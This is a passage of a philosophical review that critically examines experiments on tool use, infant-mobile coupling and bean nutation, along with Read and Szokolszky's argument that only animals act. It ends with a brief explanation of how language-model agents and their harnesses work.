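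Dotov and colleagues wanted to know how the movement at one moment was related to movements much earlier. Nobody pushes a mouse perfectly evenly. If each small deviation were independent of the ones before it, the deviations would form white noise, like a series of coin tosses. In a series with long-range correlation, a stretch of harder pushes makes further hard pushes more likely, over several seconds as well as fractions of a second. Researchers call this pattern 1/f scaling, or pink noise, because the power of fluctuations at frequency f is proportional to 1/f. Fluctuations that occur once a second have twice the power of those that occur twice a second.

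To measure the correlation, one adds up the deviations to get a running total, cuts it into windows, removes the straight-line trend from each window and calculates how far the total strays from that trend. The typical size of this fluctuation, F, grows with the length of the window, n:

F(n) ∝ n^α.

Making the window four times as long doubles the size of the fluctuations for white noise, where α is 0.5, and quadruples it for pure 1/f noise, where α is 1.

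Inferring a single system from this number requires a theory about where the correlation comes from. If separate components with fixed jobs produced the movement, there would be no obvious reason for its fast and slow fluctuations to be related. Dotov and colleagues therefore attributed the relation to "interaction-dominant dynamics", in which each process changes how the others behave. They measured the movement where the hand meets the mouse, so they inferred that the interacting system included the mouse.

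While the mouse worked normally, α was significantly above 0.5. It fell during the disturbance and recovered afterwards. Dotov and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would disappear, but it stayed just above the level of white noise. They explained that they had tuned the disturbance to leave people some control, and noted that Heidegger's unready hammer is also still in use. The remaining correlation could also come from their method, because they calculated α over blocks of five seconds, so every block that covered the disturbance also contained at least two seconds of ordinary movement.

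A second experiment tested whether the fault drew people's attention. The analysis included nine of the thirteen participants, because two had let the dot escape and two had forgotten to start counting again. This time the disturbance lasted six seconds. People counted much more slowly during it and then returned to their earlier pace, as one would expect if they had begun to attend to the mouse.

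### What the correlation can show

The correlation also appears outside tool use. Van Orden, Holden and Turvey, in *Self-Organization of Cognitive Performance*, found 1/f scaling in simple reaction times and in the time people take to name a word. Researchers disagree about its cause. According to Kello, Beltz and colleagues in *The Emergent Coordination of Cognitive Function*, some consider it a by-product of ongoing processes in the brain or body, while others consider it a basic feature of how physiological and cognitive functions arise. In 2005, Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff questioned the data and analyses behind such findings, and Van Orden, Holden and Turvey defended the second view in response in *Human Cognition and 1/f Scaling*.

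A year after their mouse experiment, Nie, Dotov and Chemero accepted part of the criticism in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality* (2011), conceding that a system of separate components can also generate 1/f noise. They reanalysed their recordings with a measure they considered more reliable, multifractality, the extent to which the scaling exponent differs between small and large fluctuations. The spread of exponents averaged 0.236 before the disturbance, 0.202 during it and 0.199 afterwards.

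The fall during the disturbance fits Nie and colleagues' theory, but the lack of any recovery is harder to reconcile with it. If the spread indicates whether the mouse belongs to the system, the mouse was still not part of the system after it was working properly again. They had not predicted this and suggested that the disturbance had been taxing. With six participants, the difference between the three periods only just reached statistical significance.

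The effect has also been found in people other than those six. In *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) used a stronger disturbance and found that people steered worse but remembered more features irrelevant to the task. A second experiment replicated these results, and the multifractal measures again suggested that the tool was less integrated. A replication by a group with no stake in the theory would be useful.

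But even if the effect is reliable, it has a simpler explanation. The disturbance added random noise to the pointer's position. A person trying to correct random jumps will make more random corrections, so her movements could become more like white noise whether or not the mouse had ever been part of her.

In *Bee-ing In the World*, Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand object that an agent is never decoupled from her environment. They think people with a faulty mouse are moving sensibly, to fix the fault or find out what it is. In their own experiment, ten students wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to keep their gaze on a buzzing virtual bee. The bee became invisible after 12 seconds, and 12 seconds later its sound stopped indicating its direction. The researchers then restored the directional sound, and later the sight of the bee. They applied the same kind of analysis to the angle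 between the person's gaze and the bee. The exponent averaged 0.33 when people could see and hear the bee, 0.52 when they could only hear it, and 0.68 when they had no information about its location.

So here the exponent rose as people lost contact with their target. If a value between 0.5 and 1 were a sign of integration, people would have been most integrated with the bee when they couldn't find it. The comparison with Dotov and colleagues' work isn't exact, because they measured the hand's acceleration and this experiment measured error. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues give a more natural interpretation, that a low exponent means people are quickly correcting their errors. Still, their result shows that the exponent's meaning depends on what researchers measure and what the person is trying to do.

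*Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (Favela, Amon and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest attempt to use such patterns as evidence for extended cognition. Blindfolded people judged whether they could walk through gaps 40 to 75 centimetres wide, using either a wooden rod or an Enactive Torch, a handheld device that vibrates more strongly on the wrist when a surface is nearer. (The number of participants is 19 in the abstract and 27 in the method section.) With both tools and at every width, their hand movements showed stable self-similarity, meaning a similar statistical pattern at different timescales. Favela and colleagues conclude that person and tool can count as one extended cognitive system, though they say that one form of self-similarity is not enough to prove it.

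The experiment had no condition in which the same hand explored the gap without a tool, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the tool and how much from the way people move their arms. The paper also mentions that the heart, the brain and the World Wide Web all show self-similarity. Self-similarity might therefore be evidence that many parts form one system, but it can't be a mark of agency, since few people think the heart or the web is an agent.

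Someone who holds that only the organism acts can accept all these results. On this view, the student controls the pointer and changes how she moves when it malfunctions. A scientist may have to study the mouse too, but it would no more take part in the action than stairs take part in climbing. Someone who holds that agency belongs to organism and environment together will say that the student and the working mouse act as a unit, and that this unit shrinks when the mouse fails.

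Researchers could help to choose between these explanations by making the dot jump at random while the mouse kept working, and adjusting the jumps until the game was as hard as with the faulty mouse. If the correlation fell by the same amount, the drop would reflect noise or difficulty. If it fell only when the mouse was at fault, the case for a boundary that includes the mouse would be stronger. Even then, the person and mouse would form a larger agent, like Clark and Chalmers's Otto with his notebook, rather than a partnership.

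### An infant tied to a mobile

Researchers can study how control over something begins by observing infants. In a method older than the dynamical theories, psychologists tie a ribbon from a baby's foot to an overhead mobile, so that kicking moves the mobile. Babies usually kick more, and the traditional explanation is that the mobile's movement rewards them.

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) tracked the mobile and the feet of 16 infants, aged three to four months, 100 times a second. The ribbons ran to a sensor that switched on a motor, and larger kicks made the mobile turn faster. The tethered phase lasted up to six minutes and the others up to two, but the researchers ended a phase early if the baby cried and could not be soothed quickly. The table gives the correlations between movements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

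| Phase | What moved the mobile | Tethered foot and mobile | The two feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | – | 0.49 |
| Reactive | The experimenter | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Tethered | The infant's foot | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Untethered | Nothing | – | 0.45 |

The rise from 0.24 to 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because the apparatus made the mobile follow the foot. The infants' own behaviour is more informative. When the experimenter turned the mobile, they moved their feet 34 per cent less than before, which is odd if the mobile's movement simply encourages kicking. In the first minute of tethering, they moved the foot at an average rate of only 6.42 metres a minute, but the rate rose to 10.12 in their most active minute. It was 10.30 after the researchers removed the ribbons, as though the infants expected the mobile to turn and were trying to restart it.

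Using the most active minute inflates the first comparison, since the highest of several readings will usually exceed the first even if activity only fluctuates. The figure for the untethered phase doesn't have this problem. However, a defender of the traditional explanation could reply that rewarded behaviour often continues for a while after the reward stops. Infants may also grow more restless the longer they lie in a crib. A comparison group who watched a replay of another baby's mobile for the same length of time would show how much of the increase depends on the infant controlling the mobile.

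### The moment of discovery

Sloan and colleagues also tried to find when an infant realised that she was moving the mobile. Their "aha" detector calculated how fast the tethered foot moved in one-minute windows and located the point where this rate increased most sharply. Infants whose activity rose enough to meet the usual criterion for learning fell into three groups, with the sharpest increase early, midway or late in the phase. The average increases were 281, 175 and 151 per cent respectively, so infants who made the discovery early also showed the largest increase.

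The clearest case is a boy, infant 104. In the first minute of tethering he moved for about three seconds at a time, froze when the mobile turned, and started again once it had stopped. After a lull, his rate of movement nearly doubled at about 95 seconds. At 170 seconds, after another pause, he began to make short, fast kicks that each turned the mobile about twice. Infant 120 met the same criterion for learning but was still speeding up gradually after six minutes.

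Sloan and colleagues think the pauses matter as much as the kicks. If a baby kicked without stopping, she could not rule out that something else was turning the mobile. By keeping still, she finds out that the mobile stops when she does. Her own activity determines what she can learn from it, as Dewey had described.

They interpret the sudden change as a phase transition, an abrupt reorganisation like water freezing, in a system that includes the infant, the brain and the environment. The evidence for this is mixed. The detector will find a sharpest increase in any record, so only the size of the increase can indicate a sudden discovery. Physical systems usually fluctuate more as they approach a transition, but infant 104's fluctuations shrank. After the transition, some infants' movement became steadier, which they attribute to better control, and other infants' movement became more variable,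 which they attribute to exploration or play. Because their account fits both patterns, neither pattern gives it much support.

The theory behind the experiment dates from 2016, when Scott Kelso proposed that agency arises from the coupling of infant and mobile. Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi explain that his model consists of differential equations in which the infant's rhythmic kicking and the mobile's rhythmic movement affect each other. The infant first moves spontaneously. As the coupling strengthens, she feels her leg move, sees the mobile turn with it and discovers herself as the one making it turn. Kelso called the resulting sense of self a "*collective effect*" of infant and mobile together.

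A sense of being an agent is different from being one, as Malafouris pointed out about potters. Kelso's claim is therefore more convincing as an account of how a baby comes to know that she can make things happen than as an account of what makes her able to act. The infants were already kicking during the baseline, when the mobile hung still. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, date the first spontaneous movements to about seven and a half weeks of gestation. They too model the mobile experiment as a dynamical system, and they say it is still unclear how such movements become organised into actions.

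One could reply that spontaneous kicks aren't yet actions, and that the baby becomes an agent only when she kicks in order to turn the mobile. That is a reasonable criterion, and it implies that agency can't begin without the mobile or something like it. But the baby could need the mobile to become an agent without her agency belonging partly to the mobile.

Someone who attributes agency to organism and environment together can say that controlled movement of the mobile exists only in the coupled pair, and that a scientist who recorded the infant alone would miss the transition. Someone who holds that only the organism acts can give a strong reply based on the design of the apparatus. The rule connecting sensor to motor stayed the same throughout the tethered phase, so any change in how the pair behaved had to come from the infant. She paused, tried again and kept kicking after the ribbons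 were gone, while the mobile turned only when a kick switched on the motor.

This mobile therefore could not have provided evidence of shared regulation. Researchers would need a mobile that could adjust its own response. They could then weaken the connection between baby and mobile and watch how the earlier pattern returned. If it always returned through changes in the baby's kicking, the baby alone would be regulating it. If the mobile's adjustments restored it while the baby kicked as before, the baby would not be the only regulator. Enactivists would still ask whether anything was at stake for the mobile.

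### Beans and a pole

Adults and infants are agents on almost any view, but whether plants are agents is disputed. The tip of a growing bean shoot swings around in rough circles or ellipses, a movement called nutation that Charles Darwin described. When the shoot meets a support, it can climb it. If the shoot guides its swing towards a support before touching it, that would be some reason to say it acts.

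Raja, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *The dynamics of plant nutation*, grew ten pairs of common bean plants in identical cylindrical booths, one plant to a booth. In each pair, one booth also contained a pole 90 centimetres high, 30 centimetres from the plant. An overhead camera took a picture every minute until the plant beside the pole touched it. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about eight hours and compared the last six windows.

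The first of three comparisons was of harmonicity, or how far the movement departs from the smooth swing of an ideal pendulum. Neither group swung this way, and the pole made no detectable difference.

The second was predictability, measured by sample entropy. When two stretches of the record nearly match over two successive positions of the tip, the next position sometimes matches too. Sample entropy is the negative logarithm of the proportion of cases in which it does, so a lower value means a more predictable movement. The fitted baseline without a pole was 0.502, and the pole lowered it by 0.027, which corresponds to a rise in matches from about 60.5 to 62.2 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, about the same as the change from one eight-hour window to the next as the plants grew.

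The test also has a weakness, because its statistical model allowed for differences between pairs but, unlike the model for harmonicity, not between individual plants. Each plant contributed six windows, so if one plant in a pair happened to be steadier than the other, that chance difference could be counted six times as evidence that the pole had an effect.

Third, Raja and colleagues compared complexity, which they measured by checking whether irregularity persists once the fastest fluctuations are removed. The pole's effect differed between windows and timescales. After inspecting the averages, they chose three windows and two timescales for a closer test, in which irregularity persisted only in plants with a pole. Choosing data this way makes a chance pattern more likely to pass the test, so the result needs confirming in new plants with the windows fixed beforehand.

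Raja and colleagues conclude that the pole influences nutation and is probably relevant to how the plant controls it. They favour a mechanism sensitive to the position of a support over one driven only by internal oscillators. But every pole stood at the same distance, and none of the three measures concerned whether the shoot moved *towards* it. The experiment provides suggestive evidence that the pole influences nutation, but weaker evidence that it guides the shoot.

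The path of a shoot's tip also does not generally reveal which mechanism makes the shoot swing, as Bastien and Meroz (2016) argue in *The Kinematics of Plant Nutation Reveals a Simple Relation*. In a mathematical model by Agostinelli, DeSimone and Noselli (2021), in *Nutations in Plant Shoots*, a shoot begins to swing under its own weight once it reaches a critical length, even without an internal oscillator. Neither result rules out guidance by a pole, but a plant can evidently trace elaborate paths without it.

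Those who hold that only organisms act can read the experiment in two ways. If plants can act, the bean acts and the pole is the object of its action. If they can't, as Read and Szokolszky believe, the pole merely alters how the bean grows. For those who attribute agency to organism and environment together, the case is less promising than the potter's wheel, because the recordings end when the shoot first touches the pole. Until then the shoot had done nothing to the pole, so the two were not continually changing each other.

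In a more decisive experiment, researchers would move the pole partway through to see whether the shoot changed course, and compare a pole thin enough to climb with one too thick. They would also have to rule out simpler cues, such as light reflected from the pole. If shoots reliably corrected their course towards the climbable pole, it would be harder to argue that they merely grow. That would widen the range of organisms that act, but it would not make the pole an agent.

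## 2024: the argument that only animals act

In *What Animals Can Do* (2024), the psychologists Catherine Read and Agnes Szokolszky argue that only animals, including humans, perform actions. They accept the mutuality of animal and environment but hold that agency is asymmetric, in that only the animal acts. They would presumably deny that a bean shoot was acting even if it reliably steered towards a pole.

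Read and Szokolszky wrote for biologists and philosophers of biology. The philosopher Marjorie Grene had complained in 1993 that nobody had assimilated Gibson's theory of knowledge as it deserved, and they want to bring it into biology. They favour organicism, an approach that studies life at the level of whole organisms instead of genes or populations. Biologists have looked to natural selection as the source of evolutionary change, but Read and Szokolszky point out that individual organisms are sources of change too. They think ecological psychologists have always assumed that animals are agents but have neglected to work out what this means.

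### The argument in six steps

Read and Szokolszky do not number their premises, but their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Agency is the capacity to act, and to act is to initiate one's own behaviour.
2. Acting and perceiving always go together, so anything that acts also perceives.
3. Perceiving runs one way. Patterns in light, sound and other energy specify the surroundings to the animal, but they don't specify the animal to its lifeless surroundings.
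4. Lifeless surroundings therefore neither perceive nor act. Animals act on them.
5. Plants move, but their movements are metabolic processes that they do not initiate. Animals are therefore the only agents.
6. An organism–environment system includes an animal but is not itself an animal, so it is not an agent.

They call the last conclusion "somewhat radical" because many ecological psychologists take the organism–environment system as their unit of study. The environment is still important in their account, since no animal could act without one. They use the term "surround" for the environment as it exists for a particular animal.

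The claim that perceiving runs one way relies on a comparison with musical instruments. When two strings are an octave apart, plucking either one can make the other vibrate. Read and Szokolszky think that perceiving is also a kind of resonance, in which an animal's perceptual systems respond to structure in the energy around it, but that this resonance works in only one direction. Light from a table specifies the table to a person who looks at it, but the light that the person reflects onto the table doesn't specify anything to the table.

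To explain why agency should begin with animals, they draw on the philosopher Helmuth Plessner. A plant's metabolic organs are on its surface, so it takes in what it needs by direct contact with its surroundings. An animal's metabolic organs are inside its body, which makes it more independent but also means it has to establish a new kind of contact with the world, by perceiving and acting.

### Crossing a room

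Read and Szokolszky's main example is a person who walks through a room towards a doorway, avoiding the furniture. As she moves, the visual texture expands around the point she is heading for, and the edge of a chair gradually covers part of the wall behind it and uncovers another part. These changes specify the floor that supports her, the clear path and the doorway. The walker and the room create this changing pattern together, since her movement makes it flow and the chair gives the edge its shape, but only she *acts* in creating it.

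Suppose another person, or a dog, comes towards her through the same room. Each can see the other, and they adjust their paths to get past. Read and Szokolszky say that the two "co-resonate". A surround can thus contain agents, and the dog differs from the chair because, like her, it perceives and acts.

In an enactivist account, *Being Perceived and Being “Seen”*, Brancazio (2020) similarly argues that interacting with another agent differs from interacting with an object because both agents regulate the interaction. The interaction can also develop an organization of its own. For example, two people who meet in a doorway may keep stepping to the same side and block each other, although both want to get through. Read and Szokolszky explain why the other person is different from a chair, but not how two agents can get into a pattern that neither intended. The pattern isn't evidence of a third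 agent, however, because it lasts only as long as the two people keep stepping.

### Acts, actions and activities

Read and Szokolszky also propose provisional definitions, in which an act is goal-directed behaviour that originates with the organism, acts combine into actions, and actions combine into activities. For example, stepping around a chair could be an act, crossing the room an action, and leaving for work an activity. Holding still is also an act, as when a cat waits beside a mouse hole. They leave open whether the behaviour of every animal has this nested structure.

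The scheme fits a walker better than the bacterium *E. coli*, which Read and Szokolszky count among the things that perceive and act. No single tumble of the cell is aimed at anything, so by their definition it isn't an act. But the sequence of runs and tumbles that takes the cell towards sugar looks purposeful. Here the goal seems to belong to the pattern of behaviour, not to the small units from which they want to build that pattern.

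### Duals and dynamical systems

Shaw and Turvey had described animal and environment as mathematical duals. Read and Szokolszky object that an organism differs in kind from its surround. The organism is alive, and the surround is outside it, even if the surround contains other living things. This is a good objection to treating the whole relation as a duality, but it does not affect the narrower claim that affordances and abilities imply each other.

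Read and Szokolszky are equally dissatisfied with dynamical systems theory. Fultot, Nie and Carello sought a description of perceiving and acting that would apply to any end-directed physical system, living or not. In their 2020 paper on enactivism, Read and Szokolszky complained that this approach ignores the organism, and in 2024 they add that the concept of a dynamical system is too broad to capture agency.

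Dynamical systems theory is certainly too broad to define agency, since it also covers pendulums. But a theory can apply to agents without defining them. Newton's laws apply to both birds and stones, and biologists still need them to study flight. Similarly, a dynamical model could describe exactly how a walker steers around a chair without settling who or what is acting.

### Three opponents

Read and Szokolszky offer their view as an alternative to several others, beginning with the idea that affordances invite behaviour. They object that this idea "distributes" agency across organism and environment. But the 2017 article they cite already treats agency as the animal's capacity to modulate the influence of affordances. Read and Szokolszky prefer to say that the animal acts out of interest and perceives affordances that have meaning for it. This describes an affordance's attraction differently,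 but both sides already agree that it is the animal that acts.

They also object that enactivists ascribe agency to embodied minds instead of perceiving organisms. This objection might apply to Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi, who describe the lived body as a centre of agency and experience, although a lived body is arguably just an organism as it experiences itself. The objection doesn't fit enactivism in general. Harry Heft, an ecological psychologist, explains in *Ecological Psychology and Enaction Theory* (2020) that enactivists start from the living cell, which keeps itself stable through exchanges with its surroundings. A cell is an organism or part of one, and describing how it maintains itself doesn't require mentioning a mind.

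Read and Szokolszky also object to the view that agency emerges symmetrically from organism and environment. This objection is more successful, at least against Malafouris, who called the potter and the clay equal partners. If the clay neither perceives nor initiates anything, it isn't a partner in the action, however much it affects the shape of the pot. They attribute the symmetrical view to Hodges too, but his claim that values define agency doesn't by itself settle who acts.

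Enactivists who call agency a relation are harder to classify. Brancazio accepts this description but adds that the relation is asymmetrical and that its balance varies. The balance differs between someone looking in the fridge for a midnight snack and the same person fleeing a park in a sudden storm. The storm seems to leave her fewer choices rather than transfer some of her agency to the wind, since she still decides which way to run, and if a gust knocks her over, the fall is something that happens to her. If so, Brancazio's example is compatible with the view that only she acts.

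Enactivists had already made a version of the asymmetry of agency a condition of agency in 2009, but they support it differently from Read and Szokolszky. Enactivists appeal to how a self-maintaining body regulates its exchanges with the environment, while Read and Szokolszky appeal to direct perception.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Mutuality alone can't establish that the organism acts and the environment doesn't, because two things can shape each other whether neither, one or both of them act. Read and Szokolszky quote Costall's remark that organism and environment imply each other as rivers and riverbeds do, or walkers and beaten paths. Neither the river nor its bed acts, and only the walker acts on the path. When two people talk, each shapes what the other says, and both act.

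The inference from "only animals are agents" to "an organism–environment system is not an agent" is valid, because such a system isn't an animal. But anyone who thinks that the potter and the clay act together already rejects the premise that only animals are agents. Read and Szokolszky put the *animal's* ability to initiate actions at the core of their definition of agency, so their definition already excludes the system. The same reasoning would imply that a lifeboat crew isn't an agent, because a group of animals is not itself an animal.

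An animal perceives its lifeless surroundings, but they don't perceive it. This gives Read and Szokolszky some independent support, but it is a fact about the surroundings, not about the whole that includes the animal. A whole can act even if some of its parts don't. They accept this about bodies, because they hold that an animal perceives although its cells don't. So the fact that a chair doesn't perceive can't by itself show that a walker and a chair together don't act.

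Read and Szokolszky could make a stronger argument from their own premises. In their view, an agent perceives and acts on a surround, which for the walker includes the chair, the floor and the doorway. If the walker and everything around her formed a single agent, that agent would have no surround. But a smaller combination, such as the potter and her wheel, would still have one. To show that this combination is not an agent, they would have to show that the potter does all the perceiving and initiating, and that the wheel is at most an extension of her body.

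One-way perception is also too common to distinguish agents. In their 2020 paper, Read and Szokolszky compared perception to the polar planimeter, which registers the area of a shape while the shape registers nothing about the planimeter. A radio likewise picks up a distant station that doesn't pick up the radio, and neither device acts. Read and Szokolszky can answer that only living animals perceive, but then agents differ from these devices in being animals, not in the direction of the resonance.

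The asymmetry also doesn't depend on Gibson's theory. A psychologist who believes that perception requires inner representations could make the same argument by saying that the walker represents the chair but not vice versa. The asymmetry is therefore more secure than Read and Szokolszky suggest, because it would hold even if the theory of direct perception turned out to be wrong.

### What it takes to initiate something

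The argument depends heavily on the word "initiate", which can mean several things. If animals initiate only the movements that nothing outside them prompts, a goalkeeper who dives for a ball is not acting. Read and Szokolszky can't mean this, because they say that animals act in coordination with their surroundings. If a movement only has to begin inside the body, cramps and heartbeats are acts. Requiring the movement to serve a goal excludes cramps, but it doesn't exclude heartbeats or a plant's growth towards the light.

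A more promising interpretation is that the animal as a whole starts the movement and could have refrained from it. Read and Szokolszky seem to mean this when they write that an animal can fail to act but a plant can't fail to metabolise. The comparison is uneven, because an animal can't stop metabolising either. To compare them fairly, we would have to ask whether the plant could have refrained from turning towards the light, or a bacterium from tumbling.

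Read and Szokolszky's account also seems to imply that an animal acts for as long as it lives. They hold that animals always perceive themselves and their surroundings, that all perceiving involves acting, and that even holding still is an act. A defender could reply that the animal needn't perform any *particular* act, since the walker could have stopped at the chair instead of going around it. That reply is sensible, but it makes agency depend on control over alternatives, and Read and Szokolszky don't explain how an animal exercises that control. Reed tried to explain it with his theory of competing perception–action cycles.

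Read and Szokolszky cite Dewey's 1896 paper as a classic source for their approach, but it creates a difficulty for them. If Dewey was right that behaviour is continuous, there may be no moment at which the child who reaches for the candle initiates anything. It would be odd to say that she initiated her activity as a whole, since that began in the womb. "Control" may be a better word than "initiate" for what the walker does all the way across the room.

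### Where the animals end

Read and Szokolszky write that all animal organisms perceive directly, "including single-celled organisms", and give *E. coli* as their example, although biologists don't classify it as an animal. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that single-celled organisms and plants evolve through direct metabolic contact with their surroundings, "without the need for perceiving". Since they hold that acting and perceiving go together, the first passage implies that *E. coli* is an agent and the second implies that it may not be. The bacterium also falls on the plant side of Plessner's contrast, because it absorbs its food through its surface.

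Read and Szokolszky acknowledge that biologists have no accepted way of dividing bacteria into proto-animals and proto-plants. They ask whether agency might require many cells, and leave a detailed distinction between plants and animals to future work. They also say that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no brain and isn't an animal, forms its own surround while navigating towards food. Crippen argues in *Enactive Pragmatism and Ecological Psychology* (2020) that the mould acts on affordances it has constructed in slime.

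Colonies of the green alga *Volvox* swim towards light, but Read and Szokolszky don't regard this as action, because they consider it a metabolic process. They do regard it as action when *E. coli* swims towards sugar, and they give no test that would separate the two cases. Internal chemistry drives the movement of both organisms, and both tend to reach something they need.

A movement can also be both metabolic and directed. The biologists Alexandre and Zhulin observed that bacteria respond more strongly to a sugar if they have grown on it. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010) describes computer simulations of cells whose swimming depends on their metabolism. In one simulation, the cells needed two substances but started without either. One substance lay in a strip on the left, and the other formed a gradient centred on the right. The gradient attracted cells only after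 they had happened to swim into the strip and absorb the first substance. A simulation can't show how *E. coli* works, but it shows that a movement can't be excluded from action just because it is metabolic.

Read and Szokolszky's thesis therefore depends on what they mean by "animal". If they mean a member of the animal kingdom, the thesis is bold, but their own examples count against it. If they mean any organism that perceives and acts, *E. coli* can qualify, but then the claim that only animals act is true by definition. They lean towards the second meaning when they suggest that definitions of perceiving and acting might one day help biologists classify organisms. Such a category could be useful, but biologists would have to investigate which organisms belong to it and couldn't exclude plants or algae in advance.

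### How a bacterium detects change

The case for including *E. coli* comes from *A mechanism for the direct perception of change*, a 1988 paper by Pittenger and Dent (the name Read published under at the time). An animal could detect change by storing an earlier state of its surroundings and comparing it with the present one. Pittenger and Dent argued that a bacterium needs no such comparison. They relied on Koshland's model, in which a change in concentration alters the balance of a regulator substance inside the cell, which in turn changes how often the cell tumbles.

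A simplified model shows how this could work. Let *c* be the concentration of sugar outside the cell, and let *m* be the level of an internal substance that follows *c* with a delay of T seconds:

rate of change of m = (c − m) / T.

Suppose the cell tumbles less often when *c* is greater than *m*. In a uniform solution *m* catches up with *c*, and the cell tumbles at its normal rate. If the concentration rises steadily by r units a second, *m* stays behind by

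c − m = r × T.

If the delay is 4 seconds and the concentration rises by 0.5 units a second, the gap is 2 units, whether the concentration is 10 or 100. The gap therefore corresponds to the change in concentration, and the cell doesn't have to store separate past values.

Experiments support the general idea. Researchers abruptly moved bacteria from one uniform concentration of an attractant to another, so the concentration changed over time but not across space. After a decrease the cells tumbled, and after an increase they swam unusually smoothly. Both effects gradually wore off, as they would if an internal substance were catching up with the new concentration.

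But biologists commonly say that this mechanism involves a rudimentary memory. In the simplified model, *m* depends on the concentration over the preceding seconds, so one can call *m* a trace of the past and the gap a comparison. One can also say, with Pittenger and Dent, that the whole cell responds directly to change. Both descriptions involve the same chemistry, so if agency depended on which is right, it would be difficult to find any experiment on the cell that could show whether it acts.

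A more recent finding qualifies the premise that a bacterium is too small to respond to anything but changes over time. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* (Wheeler, Foster and Durham, 2024) reports that single cells moving on surfaces can also detect differences in space. A defender of direct perception could still say that these cells perceive the spatial gradient directly. But the finding weakens the parallel with the walker, who gets information about depth and direction from the flow that her own movement produces.

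### Agency in the rest of biology

Many philosophers of biology ascribe agency much more widely than Read and Szokolszky do. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, defines agents as systems that pursue goals of their own. For Fulda, the signs of agency in a system's behaviour are persistence, which means staying on course towards a goal despite disturbances, and plasticity, which means changing course when circumstances require it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle shows both, because it would have turned left if the gazelle had. So does an amoeba hunting another single-celled organism. A guided missile behaves in a similar way, but Fulda doesn't count it as an agent, because its designers gave it its goal.

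This approach is easier to apply than asking whether an organism initiates its behaviour. If a bean shoot changed course when researchers moved the pole, that would be evidence of plasticity, but it is much less clear what result would show that the shoot had initiated its movement. However, the criteria of persistence and plasticity may be too easy to satisfy, since Fulda finds signs of agency in DNA repair and protein folding.

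Fulda compares two theories of what makes an organism an agent. One is from Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's 2015 book on biological autonomy, which develops the enactivist idea of a self-maintaining system. They attribute agency to the functions that regulate the system's exchanges with its surroundings. A bacterium's flagella serve such a function when they move it towards food. Fulda objects that this makes all goals depend on survival, whereas an animal may try to catch an insect or lower its temperature slightly and won't die if it fails.

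In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), Denis Walsh starts instead from how organisms behave in their environments. He explains behaviour through an organism's goals, the affordances it meets and its repertoire of responses. A bacterium's chemistry explains how it reached the sugar on one occasion, while its goal explains why it would probably have taken another route if that one had failed. Fulda objects that the theory leaves out the physical conditions that make such behaviour possible, and so draws no sharp line between agents and other things.

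Fulda's solution is to combine Walsh's theory with Moreno and Mossio's, using viscosity as a model. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but all of them resist flowing to some degree, and physicists can define viscosity by that behaviour alone. The molecules explain how each liquid produces it. Fulda proposes that Walsh's theory should likewise define agency, and that Moreno and Mossio's should explain how living bodies produce it. If this is right, whether an organism is an agent doesn't depend on whether it is an animal.

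Fulda also says that, on Walsh's theory, agency is a property of the whole system of bacterium and glucose, which appears to contradict Read and Szokolszky directly. But in his example the bacterium has the goal and selects a response from its repertoire, while the glucose has neither goals nor responses. The glucose helps explain the bacterium's behaviour, but Fulda gives no reason to think that it acts. His account can therefore treat the organism as the agent, even though it defines agency in terms of properties of the whole system.

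It is unclear how far Read and Szokolszky disagree with these biologists. They say their argument is neutral about other types or levels of agency in nature, but also that non-animals *cannot* be agents. These statements are consistent only if the second is about one kind of agency, which consists in perceiving and acting. In that case a plant could have another kind of agency, such as the capacity to direct its own development, and perhaps an organism–environment system could too. Their most radical conclusion would then be that such a system isn't an agent in the way an animal is.

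One disagreement remains even on this reading. Neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, pursue bacteria through the body and engulf them, much as an amoeba pursues its prey. Fulda treats the two pursuits as the same kind of goal-directed behaviour. Read and Szokolszky hold that cells within an organism don't perceive, because they are components of it, so on their account the neutrophil doesn't act. They could point out that the neutrophil protects the body while the amoeba feeds itself, but behaviour that benefits something else can still be action, as when a worker bee dies defending its hive.

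## 2023 to 2026: whether an AI system can be an agent in its own right

AI researchers use the word "agent" much more freely than philosophers and biologists usually do. In the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count anything as an agent if it senses its environment and acts on it. An automatic door fits this description because it detects people and opens for them. Wong (2025) points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that the textbook assumes, without defending it, that artificial systems are agents, although AI researchers are more careful about claiming that their systems understand anything.

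Other definitions add conditions. One from 1996 requires an agent to pursue its own agenda over time, and recent ones mostly require it to break a complex task into steps and carry them out with little supervision. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) repeats a 2009 complaint by enactivists that many such definitions depend on words like "action" and "goal" without defining them. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) sees a tension between the computational and philosophical uses of the word, because AI researchers often describe agents without supposing that they have experiences or bear moral responsibility.

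### How an AI agent works

The products that companies now sell as agents are built around a language model, a neural network that calculates how probable each possible next word in a text is. After "Elephants don't play", for example, a trained model gives "chess" a high probability. Software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces only text.

The software around the model, called a harness, allows this text to have effects. It gives the model a task and describes the commands it can use. When the model produces a command in the right form, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of Coscientist, a system that had the task of performing a chemical reaction. The model produced the word "GOOGLE" followed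 by search terms, which made a search program look up suitable conditions, and the system later performed the reaction in a real laboratory.

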